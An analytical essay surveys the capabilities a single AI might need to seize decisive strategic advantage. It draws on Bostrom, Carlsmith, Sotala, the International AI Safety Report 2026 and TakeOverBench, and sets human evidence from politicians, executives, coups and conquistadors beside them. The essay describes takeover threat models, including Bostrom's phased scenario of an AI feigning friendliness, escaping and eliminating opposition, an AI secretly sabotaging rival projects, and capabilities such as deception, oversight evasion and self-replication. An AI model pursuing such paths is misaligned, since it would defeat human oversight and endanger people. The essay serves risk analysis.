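# Which capabilities would let a single AI seize decisive strategic advantage?

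## What does it mean for an AI to seize decisive strategic advantage?

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it is used in the study of risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It applies to a catastrophe scenario in which a single AI system gets so far ahead of everyone else, including governments, that nobody can stop it. Other scenarios involve many systems, people who misuse AI, or a gradual handover of decisions to machines. The single-system scenario depends heavily on the system's abilities, so evaluating it requires asking what the system would have to be good at, and how good.

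A decisive strategic advantage is a position that an actor can hold without using it. Writers on the subject often cite the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats that monopoly as a decisive strategic advantage that the Americans chose not to use. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a weekly post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested the same thing. Another doubted it, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might only have sent its army across the rest of Europe.

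The doubt seems fair, because wrecking an opponent is easier than ruling it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that domination may require a position that no present or future attack can overturn. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how rival states might react to powerful AI, defines the advantage as getting one's way across all levers of power and being able to keep doing so indefinitely.

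An AI could cause a disaster without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, the researcher Kaj Sotala proposed the term major strategic advantage for advantages sufficient "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of serious worldwide harm with ten million deaths or more.

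His scenarios show the difference between a decisive and a major advantage. In one, Google follows an AI's good strategic advice and grows too powerful for society to restrain. Code that the AI wrote secretly sabotages other AI projects until Google is the dominant power on Earth, with the AI in effective control, which gives the AI a decisive advantage. In another, several escaped AIs, none of them enormously capable, attack early because each expects a stronger rival to take over if it waits. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them, but their advantage is only major because no AI ends up in charge. An AI that ruined civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would also have had a major advantage.

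### Models, agents and copies

Most of the evidence about current AI abilities comes from language models. A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Predicting well requires some grasp of what the text is about, so pretraining gives the model broad knowledge, from organic chemistry to how to write an apology letter.

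In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards the behaviour that scored well. The method works best where scoring takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, such as checking whether a computer program passes its tests. Nobody has a comparable score for holding a coalition of governments together for ten years. The resulting skills will therefore probably be uneven, which researchers call jaggedness.

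Takeover scenarios concern AI agents. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a browser or a command line, and let it pursue a goal over many steps, where it reads the result of each action before choosing the next.

They also tend to concern groups of AIs. A company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies of it at once, if it has the hardware, and it is not obvious whether that makes one AI or thousands. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a single AI as one copy of a set of weights and counts every other copy as a different AI. He expects some odd results from this definition, and cares more about how easily the copies can coordinate, whether they have reason to, and how likely their goals are to go wrong in the same way. A thousand copies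 have to exchange messages to coordinate, which overseers can monitor, whereas one copy is coordinated with itself by default. The copies probably share long-term goals, since they share weights, but Carlsmith points out that each might want power for itself, like clones of a psychopathic egoist.

Most of the relevant scenarios require a workforce, so it is more useful to count a model and any copies of it that act towards a common end as a single AI. This is looser than Carlsmith's usage. A drawback is that coordination among the copies becomes another capability the system needs.

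An AI is misaligned when its goals diverge from those of the people who build or operate it. This does not require malice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective is enough, because more resources and continued operation can help an AI achieve a goal that has nothing to do with power. They add that this does not mean every capable AI will seek power.

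### Capability profiles

A capability profile is a list of skill levels, one for each domain that matters. Bostrom expected AIs to have very different skill profiles, according to *Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject. One system might write software better than any living engineer, negotiate about as well as an average salesperson, and lose track of any project that lasts more than a week. You would learn little about what it could do from hearing that it was smarter or dumber than humans. Bostrom's six "cognitive superpowers" and Sotala's "crucial capabilities" are two attempts to identify which skills matter.

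"Superhuman" has at least three meanings, since a system can be better than a typical person, the best person or the best organisation. In hacking, these standards are very far apart. A typical person cannot break into a well-defended network, so beating that standard means almost nothing. A system that beat the best individual hacker would be remarkable, but it might still be weaker than a state intelligence agency, which has thousands of staff and its own tools, and can spend years on a target. An AI that tried to take over the world would face organisations, so arguments about takeover usually need the third sense, but evidence from tests more often bears on the first two. Bostrom sets a higher standard than any of these, calling an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

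People easily confuse claims that a competence is necessary with claims that a profile is sufficient. A competence is necessary if no AI could take over without having it to some stated degree, and a profile is sufficient if an AI that had it could take over. One plausible route that does without the skill refutes a claim of necessity. For example, if an AI could buy or talk its way into every computer system it needed, hacking would not be necessary. Sufficiency is much harder to establish, because the claim has to account for every skill the AI would need along the whole path. Someone who says that superhuman hacking would be enough usually means superhuman hacking along with sound planning, passable persuasion and enough reliability to avoid ruinous mistakes along the way, and these unmentioned skills may be harder to build than the hacking.

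Sotala thinks that many different combinations of abilities, some of which nobody has thought of yet, could be as dangerous as superintelligence. He uses this to answer the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions and so no AI will simply be "superintelligent". He replies that an AI would need to excel only in the dimensions that matter for the danger at hand. If he is right about the number of combinations, few skills can be strictly necessary, because a necessary skill would have to appear in all of them.

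### Sufficient for whom, and against whom?

An AI could plan better than any general staff or corporate board but have only ordinary human skill at everything else. If it ran on a laptop with an internet connection and no money, it might know exactly which moves would bring it power, but it would first have to earn or steal funds, win over people who have no reason to trust it, find more hardware, and avoid detection throughout. It would do each of these only as well as an ordinary person, and the laptop's owner could shut it down.

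If the same planner ran a company with billions in the bank, the company's engineers, lawyers and salespeople would supply the skills it lacks, and the money would buy the rest. The planner's own capabilities would be unchanged, yet they might plausibly be sufficient for a great deal that was out of reach before. Sotala lists several reasons why people might willingly put an AI in charge, including competitive pressure, and adds that the AI hardly needs formal control. An AI that officially only gives advice could be in charge in practice if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

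Even the company might not be enough. Grace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part, observed that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement was too strong, since an AI could aim to overpower a few armed forces, or steal wealth faster than the economy creates it, without outproducing everyone. Christiano replied that this assumes the AI is better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought it more likely that governments would seize an economically dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with plundering everyone else.

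The example depends on the AI's starting resources, its access to the world, the opposition, and the defenders' AI tools. A claim that some capability profile is sufficient means little until its author specifies all four.

Someone with the right access can cause a catastrophe with little skill. Sotala remarks that a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with merely human intelligence. This ability would be a major advantage, but nowhere near a decisive one.

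Bostrom asked what abilities a patient, internally united agent, careful about risks to its own survival, would need to take over much of the accessible universe if nobody opposed it. He concluded that the level of ability required appears to be low, and that humanity's present intelligence already exceeds it. On this view, most of the difficulty in world domination comes from other people trying to prevent it.

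Opponents also change over time, and a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Similarly, Sotala declines to name a fixed danger level for biological weapons skill because the level depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Defenders' own AI systems matter too. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of national races to build advanced AI, it is plausible that a very advanced system would give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals who had only today's AI but not over rivals one step behind.

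Carlsmith makes the same point about a single rogue system. He argues that somewhat weaker AIs will already exist when the first superintelligent agent appears. Its developer will probably be using many of them for security and to monitor it, and competitors will have others. He is unsure how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only slightly more capable than humans. But he suspects that even a minimal superintelligence would escape the best existing containment if it appeared in the present world. Christiano made a similar forecast in 2014. He wrote that an AI might do reasonably well in open conflict with an unprepared world, but that he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

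Defenders' AIs help only if they stay on the defenders' side. Carlsmith worries that people who rely on powerful AIs to check one another become vulnerable to several of them going rogue, together or separately.

### Ability, motive and opportunity

Everything so far concerns whether an AI could take over, not whether it would try. Carlsmith has the clearest framework for separating these questions. He sorts the conditions for dangerous power-seeking into agency, motivation and incentives. The agency conditions are that the system can make plans and choose between them, its plans drive its behaviour, it sticks to them, and it considers a plan for seizing power. The motivation conditions require the system to care, at least in part, about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for seized power to be useful. The incentive conditions require its best plan for going rogue to beat its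 best plan for behaving.

That last comparison has a simple form if one treats the AI as roughly weighing expected value, as Carlsmith does in an earlier version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Let p be its estimated chance of success and A the value it places on having the power. Let I be its aversion to what it would have to do on the way, F its aversion to trying and failing, and S the value of its best well-behaved alternative. Going rogue is then the rational choice when

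p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of success, and she would have to live on the run afterwards. With the invented values A = 10, I = 2, F = 6 and S = 2, the left side comes to 1 and she stays honest. If her chance of success rises to 95 per cent and her character stays the same, the left side comes to 7.3.

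An AI's ability therefore affects its decision about whether to attempt a takeover. An AI that is almost certain to succeed can ignore F. If it also has many easy routes to choose from, it can probably find one that it has no scruples about, so I shrinks towards zero and the only remaining condition is A > S. A mild preference for having power would then be enough. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on this extreme case, and he faults his own 2021 report for doing the same. When takeover is difficult or uncertain, the AI's particular motives matter a great deal, and so does what its developers offer it for good behaviour.

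The capability level at which an AI would try to seize a decisive advantage can also differ from the level at which it would succeed. Sotala describes two AIs that could each gain such an advantage with enough preparation. Because each knows the other may move first, each has reason to strike early, even at poor odds.

Opportunity is separate from capability, since an AI's options depend on its environment as well as its skills. Here we consider only which capability profiles would be sufficient for decisive strategic advantage, given stated resources, access and opposition, if an AI had the motive to use them. In the Polish edition of his chapter on disjunctive scenarios, Sotala (2024) similarly separates the claim that AI could become able to do serious harm from the claim that its values could lead it to, and examines the first. Capability and motive are not perfectly separable, because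 two of the conditions that Carlsmith files under agency, making plans and sticking to them, are themselves abilities, and an AI could have every motive for takeover and still lack them.

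## Which competences have been proposed as necessary or sufficient?

Bostrom wrote the best-known list of takeover skills in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*. He names six cognitive superpowers, and *Superintelligence 8* gives the use of each in a takeover:

- Intelligence amplification, or skill at improving AI systems, lets the AI make itself smarter.
- Strategizing lets it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
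- Social manipulation helps it escape human control, win support and steer people towards what it wants them to do.
- Hacking lets it steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and offers another way out of human control.
- Technology research gives it military force, surveillance and space transport.
- Economic productivity earns it money to spend on the takeover.

Several of these competences can substitute for one another. An AI that can steal computers does not have to earn the money to buy them, and one that can persuade people to let it out of a laboratory does not have to escape by hacking. Strategizing is harder to replace, because an AI with the other five would still have to decide how to use them.

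The chapter also describes a takeover scenario in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and it increasingly helps with that work. Once it does most of the work, its intelligence rises rapidly, and it may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks. It then prepares in secret by making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be friendly, and escaping if it has to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove the opposition.

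An AI on this path needs only intelligence amplification at the start, though it may use all six of Bostrom's skills by the end. Bostrom thinks that strength in one area can produce strength in the others. If so, any one skill might be enough; otherwise, the AI would need all or most of them from the beginning. He presents the six as skills that might be particularly important, but does not call any of them necessary. He even allows that an agent strong in only a few narrow areas could take over if it had no opponents.

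The scenario also requires the AI to keep up a deception, coordinate any copies of itself, and avoid a fatal mistake throughout. Social manipulation might cover the deception, but nothing on the list obviously covers the other two.

It is also unclear why a skill would have to exceed that of the rest of civilisation combined, which is Bostrom's standard for a superpower. A thief can rob a bank without being better at theft than all other thieves and police combined. Christiano pointed out that robbing the whole world is different, but an AI might need only enough stolen money to get started.

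### Lists in which every item counts

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower bar. He gives a six-step argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and the first step describes the kind of system he is worried about. It must have three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
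- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent what gaining and keeping power would achieve.

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has agentic planning but no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may lack agentic planning, because it may not be choosing its words to advance an objective. Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether the system could predict the results of resisting shutdown, or of getting more computing power, about as well as a person could, and would use those predictions in its plans.

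All three conditions are required, but skill at any sufficiently powerful set of tasks satisfies the first. Carlsmith's list of such tasks mostly matches Bostrom's, but omits intelligence amplification as a separate item. Skill is measured against the best humans, rather than everyone else combined. Several smaller systems can meet this standard together if they more or less fully automate the task.

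Unlike advanced capability, planning and awareness affect whether an AI would try to seize power as much as whether it would succeed. Carlsmith includes them because the usual reasons for expecting an AI to seek power apply only to a system that pursues objectives and understands what power is for.

In a footnote, he says that he erred on the side of necessary conditions over sufficient ones, so some systems that meet all three might not be very threatening, alone or together. He has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and doubts that one exists. The report also focuses less than some others on scenarios where one actor dominates the world, so meeting his conditions is far from showing that a single AI could seize a decisive advantage. If Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, is right that AIs could defeat humanity without superhuman skill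 at anything, the first condition is not strictly necessary either.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, has a bolder list. Its author proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Among people, the relevant skills tend to belong to world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. In today's conditions they include at least three things:

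- accurate modelling and prediction of the world in some broad domain, especially of individuals and groups
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building
- robust planning and resource acquisition over years, with the flexibility to change plans as the situation changes

The post claims that AI will not pose an existential risk until agents match humans at strategy, which makes strategic skill necessary. It also claims that superhuman strategic skill is sufficient if alignment and control fail. On this view, humanity has lost once someone builds a strategically superhuman agent whose goals are incompatible with human interests and whose abilities nobody can accurately model and limit. Other skills matter much less, because a good strategist can get other people to supply them. For example, an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or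 persuade a human to solve it.

One commenter objected that a strategically superhuman agent would not achieve much if it were small, ran on a laptop and had hardly any money. The commenter also expected strategic agents to have only a limited advantage at first, because people would be using other AI systems. The author replied that strategic action depends on the situation, so an agent on a laptop counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable groups of humans. The commenter remained unsure, saying that even those groups are not very powerful without a lot of resources, but agreed that such a system with $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

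The reply counts money and access as part of the skill. This makes the claim that the skill is sufficient more plausible but much harder to use, because testing the model alone could not show whether a system had reached the threshold.

Another commenter pointed out that if people use AI tools to improve their strategy, the best human groups get better, and an AI might never overtake them however powerful it became. The author accepted that this was possible in principle but did not place much hope in it, since AIs could probably use many of the same aids.

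### What it takes to escape control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, has a list for a different outcome. Its subject is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its table of relevant capabilities has seven entries:

- agentic capabilities: acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating, and using tools in spite of obstacles
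- deception: behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others
- theory of mind: inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning
- situational awareness: using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested
- oversight evasion: getting around monitoring or disabling it
- persuasion: convincing people to believe or do things
- autonomous replication and adaptation: creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself

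Most of these seven would help an AI avoid being stopped. Technology research and making money, two of Bostrom's six, are not among them. This fits the outcome, since an AI that nobody could shut down would be out of control even if it ruled nothing. A system could therefore have all seven and still be far from world domination.

An earlier list was closer to Bostrom's. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which draws on the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), includes persuasion, cyber attacks, AI research and development, and earning or seizing money and computing power, alongside agency and oversight evasion. The 2026 table is explicitly a selection, and the surrounding text still mentions offensive abilities as a way for an AI to resist recapture, so the skills missing from the table have probably not been ruled out.

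According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and prevent people from taking countermeasures. It would also have to combine its abilities in sequence, over long periods, in the real world. Experts disagree about exactly which combination or level of abilities would be enough. Even if they agreed on a threshold, it would be difficult to tell when an AI had crossed it, because capabilities may interact in ways that nobody understands well.

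The first edition named two requirements, greater capabilities and their use to undermine control. The 2026 edition also counts the deployment environment as a separate factor, which covers how critical the systems around the AI are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what its operators have authorised it to do. An AI that works with cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that an equally intelligent customer service chatbot lacks.

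Sienicki and Sienicki commit themselves to even less. They describe an AI's potential for consequential independent action as a function of five factors:

Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

C is capability, A autonomy, X external access, P persistence over time, and S strategic competence. They separate S from C because solving technical problems is different from acting among opponents who respond. They leave g unspecified and do not assume that every factor must be high or that raising one always increases the danger. This is probably right, but it means that no observation could count against the formula.

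### Lists in which one item might be enough

Sotala's account of crucial capabilities is explicitly disjunctive. He notes that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have the abilities a takeover requires, and he then considers an AI with only those abilities. It might be mediocre at everything else, so someone watching for superintelligence would miss it. The abstract of his *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* adds that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to full superintelligence.

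He concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and says others no doubt exist. He chose these three because an AI could use them to inflict major damage, which supports the claim that they could give it a major strategic advantage, but not a decisive one.

Only one of Sotala's example scenarios, the Google scenario, has an AI gain a decisive advantage through crucial capabilities. The AI succeeds through strategic advice and sabotage, backed by the resources of one of the world's largest companies. Strategy is not among the three crucial capabilities he lists, so he would have to classify it as "something else".

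TakeOverBench, a website that PauseAI, a campaign group, and the Existential Risk Observatory released in January 2026, combines the two approaches. It tracks AI progress on dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. According to *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, the paper defined nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. The site then links these to four takeover scenarios, each with its own list:

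- Takeover with weapons of mass destruction has seven capabilities, among them situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation.
- Takeover by persuasion and manipulation has six, including the same four.
- Takeover by AIs that already hold powerful positions and collude has three: long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy.
- Takeover by self-improvement has one, AI development.

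Each scenario requires every capability on its list, but any one scenario would be enough for takeover. The lists for the colluding AIs and the self-improving AI have no capability in common, so by the site's account no capability is necessary for takeover in general.

The colluding AIs' list is short because they already have influence, so they have less need to hack or copy themselves. The self-improving AI's list is short because it starts with skill in AI development and presumably has to gain the other skills from that. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* cites Bostrom's book, but in Bostrom's scenario self-improvement only gets the AI as far as the secret preparation.

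TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* lists capabilities under the heading "Dangerous capabilities required", and claims that once AIs have them, takeovers like the one it describes "become possible". This is also weaker than saying the capabilities are sufficient, since a possible takeover might still be very unlikely.

### Comparing the lists

The table below marks a competence as necessary if the source treats the outcome as out of reach without it, and as sufficient if it could be enough alone. Other listed competences are contributory. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* has a useful test for this weaker category: a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. A dash means the list has no separate entry for the competence.

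| Source | Planning and strategy | Persuasion | Hacking | Technology or weapons | Money and resources | AI research | Evading control | All or any? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, per *Superintelligence 8* | contributory | contributory | contributory | contributory | contributory | sufficient, if it yields the rest | – | any, if one yields the rest |
| Carlsmith | necessary | contributory | contributory | contributory | contributory | – | – | all three conditions, but any powerful set of tasks |
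| Sotala's crucial capabilities | contributory, in one scenario | sufficient, for major advantage | sufficient, for major advantage | sufficient, for major advantage | – | – | – | any |
| *Not all capabilities will be created equal* | necessary | necessary | – | – | necessary | – | – | all |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | necessary | contributory | contributory | – | – | – | necessary | all, in a disputed combination |
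| TakeOverBench | contributory, in three of four scenarios | contributory | contributory, in two scenarios | contributory | – | sufficient, for one scenario to be possible | contributory, in two scenarios | all within a scenario, but any scenario |

Planning comes closest to being a necessary competence. Three of the six sources treat it as necessary, and TakeOverBench omits it only where the AI improves itself. But the sources mean different things by planning, which weakens their agreement. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning covers AlphaGo, whereas the LessWrong post requires plans that survive years of changing circumstances.

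No list includes hacking or technology research as a necessary capability. Every capability marked "sufficient" in the table is sufficient only under certain conditions, and no source shows that a single skill would, on its own, give an AI a decisive strategic advantage.

According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the debate also lacks concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could go from its current abilities to posing a catastrophic threat. Bostrom's four phases are a start, but a list of skills doesn't show when the AI would use each one or what happens if a step fails.

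Most of the lists also do not specify how good the AI must be. Among those that do, the standard ranges from the best humans (Carlsmith) through the best groups of humans (the LessWrong post) to the rest of civilisation combined (Bostrom). *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* acknowledges that nobody knows exactly where the red lines are, and that it is not always clear how to measure them with benchmarks.

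TakeOverBench tried to quantify the autonomy needed for takeover by using the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The site originally set its 100 per cent mark at a 50 per cent success rate on eight-hour tasks. A commenter speaking for METR, an organisation that measures time horizons, replied that eight hours was not enough autonomy for takeover and that METR's working lower bound was 40 hours. The site then moved its 100 per cent mark to 40 hours, which cut the score of a system with an eight-hour horizon from 100 to 20 per cent.

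A follow-up comment described the 40-hour figure more cautiously, as an initial guess at a warning threshold, partly for AIs that copy themselves outside human control. The commenter did not know the exact reasoning behind the figure, but noted that people cannot really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week. To do the equivalent with a 40-hour horizon while continuously evading detection, an AI would have to exploit advantages that humans lack and overcome many of its current weaknesses, such as poor performance against adversaries.

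## Which human competences have turned into power?

The lists of takeover skills are based on reasoning about AI systems that don't exist yet. There is far more evidence about how people gain power. If planning, persuasion or making money leads to power, people who are unusually good at these things should tend to gain more of it, and people who seized power should have been better at them than their opponents.

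### Politicians and chief executives

Sweden is a good place to check because its military used to test almost every man at about age 18, long before anyone knew which of them would become powerful. Conscripts took a written test of cognitive ability, scored from 1 to 9. Psychologists also interviewed them and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

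*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the cognitive and leadership scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal or national office. Average cognitive scores rose with rank, from 5.1 in the general population to 5.6 for unsuccessful council candidates, 6.0 for elected councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. Leadership ratings rose from 5.3 to 6.8 over the same steps. A typical member of parliament therefore outscored roughly four men in five on each measure.

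Family background explains only part of this. Politicians also outscored their own siblings, by 70 per cent as much as they outscored the population on the cognitive test and 78 per cent as much on leadership. But other professions attracted cleverer people, as these averages for 2011 show:

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
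| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Swedish doctors scored one point higher than members of parliament on cognitive ability and about the same on leadership, but doctors do not govern the country, presumably because most of them never wanted to. Political scientists scored higher than politicians on the cognitive test, but their leadership ratings were no higher than those of local councillors.

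It is hard to infer from such averages what power requires, because people differ in ambition. Comparing candidates with one another helps, since all of them sought office. Mayors scored an average of 0.8 points higher on the cognitive test than unsuccessful candidates, a modest gap of less than half a standard deviation. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that parties tended to put their most able candidates at the top of their lists, especially where elections were close. Ability led to office partly because organisations were looking for it and had offices to give.

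Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same military tests to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored above 83 per cent of men in cognitive ability and 92 per cent in the psychologists' rating, and was taller than 74 per cent. The researchers weighted each trait by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive, which gave 58 per cent to the psychologists' rating, 31 per cent to cognitive ability and 12 per cent to height. On this combined measure, the median large-company chief scored above 95 per cent of men.

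The remaining 5 per cent still came to more than 60,000 men. About 18,000 male managers had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief, over 100 for each man who ran a large company. The traits also accounted for only about a tenth of large-company chiefs' extra pay. Luck, connections, and skills learned after 18 could all explain some of the rest.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top, though "necessary" seems too strong. Thirty-one per cent of large-company chief executives had scored six or lower on the cognitive test, compared with 75 per cent of all men. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than the chief executives of other companies. An heir can get the job with less ability because his family owns the firm.

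### Money and speeches

Economic productivity is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, but among 7,403 Americans in a long-running national survey, Jay Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth (*Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, 2007). Each extra IQ point was associated with between $234 and $616 more income a year, after he held a variety of other factors constant. Among people with an IQ above 125, 6 per cent had reached the limit on a credit card and 11 per cent sometimes missed payments, according to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007).

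The link between IQ and income was loose. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook plot of the same people, gives a correlation of 0.30, so differences in IQ account for about 9 per cent of the variation in income.

The finding about wealth may understate the effect of intelligence. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports from the same research that each additional year of education, beyond a certain point, was associated with over $2,200 more in net worth. Intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so if Zagorsky held schooling constant, he may have hidden part of the effect of intelligence. A survey of this size would also include hardly any billionaires, whose wealth is the kind that brings power.

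Many people credit Adolf Hitler's speeches with bringing the Nazis to power, which makes him the obvious person to study for persuasion. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) uses data on his speeches between 1927 and 1933 and a difference-in-differences method. In its simplest form, this method compares the change in the Nazi vote in places where he spoke with the change in places where he did not. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups, such as one having always been more conservative.

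Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi Party's election results, according to a summary from the University of Konstanz. The exception was the 1932 presidential run-off, when he gained one to two percentage points in areas where he held rallies, IFLScience reports. That campaign lasted only a month, and his 84-year-old opponent, Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. In a Hertie School press release, Selb and Munzert recommend scepticism about the idea that charismatic leaders play a key role in the rise of right-wing populist movements.

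But the comparison would miss any votes that newspaper coverage of a speech won in places Hitler never visited. It also covers only persuasion of voters. Hindenburg won the run-off but appointed Hitler chancellor less than a year later. Rallies did not persuade Hindenburg and his advisers, and present-day experiments on AI persuasion, which mostly measure changes in individual opinions, don't address this kind of persuasion either.

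### Coups

Seizing a state by force requires winning over only a few people, but they have to be the right ones. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

Suppose two battalion commanders hear that soldiers have entered the presidential palace. The coup succeeds if both back the plotters and fails if both back the president, and in either case both commanders are safe. If they split, they have to fight each other, and the loser may face a firing squad. Once both back the same side, neither gains by switching alone. Their opinions of the president may hardly matter, because each is mainly trying to guess what the other will do.

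The same army can end up on either side of a coup, depending on what its officers expect. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers struggle to tell whether a coup has a chance, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Singh found a strong correlation between success and the plotters' ability to appear in control and certain to win. Some of the causation probably runs the other way, since plotters who are winning find it easier to look like winners.

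Someone can persuade people this way without changing their values, but usually needs rank. Singh devotes separate chapters to coups from the top, middle and bottom of the military. A general can summon the other commanders and tell them the matter is settled, but a sergeant who tried this would probably be arrested.

### Conquests by a small force

The most direct attempt to use history as evidence about AI takeover comes from Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, which he wrote for the research group AI Impacts. He describes three cases in which a small European force conquered a large region:

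- Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until a revolt drove the Spaniards out of the capital. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and won.
- Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, used him to give orders, killed him, and then ruled through puppets.
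- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains the conquerors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He says he is not an expert, but guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, including knowing when they could break a promise, whom to recruit, and how to talk their way out of hopeless positions. If so, an AI might take over with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning.

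The cases are a fair challenge to Christiano's arithmetic about outproducing the world, because an attacker can get its opponents to fight one another.

Historians tend to give more weight to local allies and disease. Allies made up around 99 per cent of the army that took the Aztec capital, so one could as easily describe the war as a revolt by the Aztecs' enemies with Spanish help. Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial and counts recruiting them as part of the skill. This is reasonable, but it means the precedent applies only where a population is as divided as the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours were. He also acknowledges that the Spaniards' claim to represent a large state may have helped them get a hearing.

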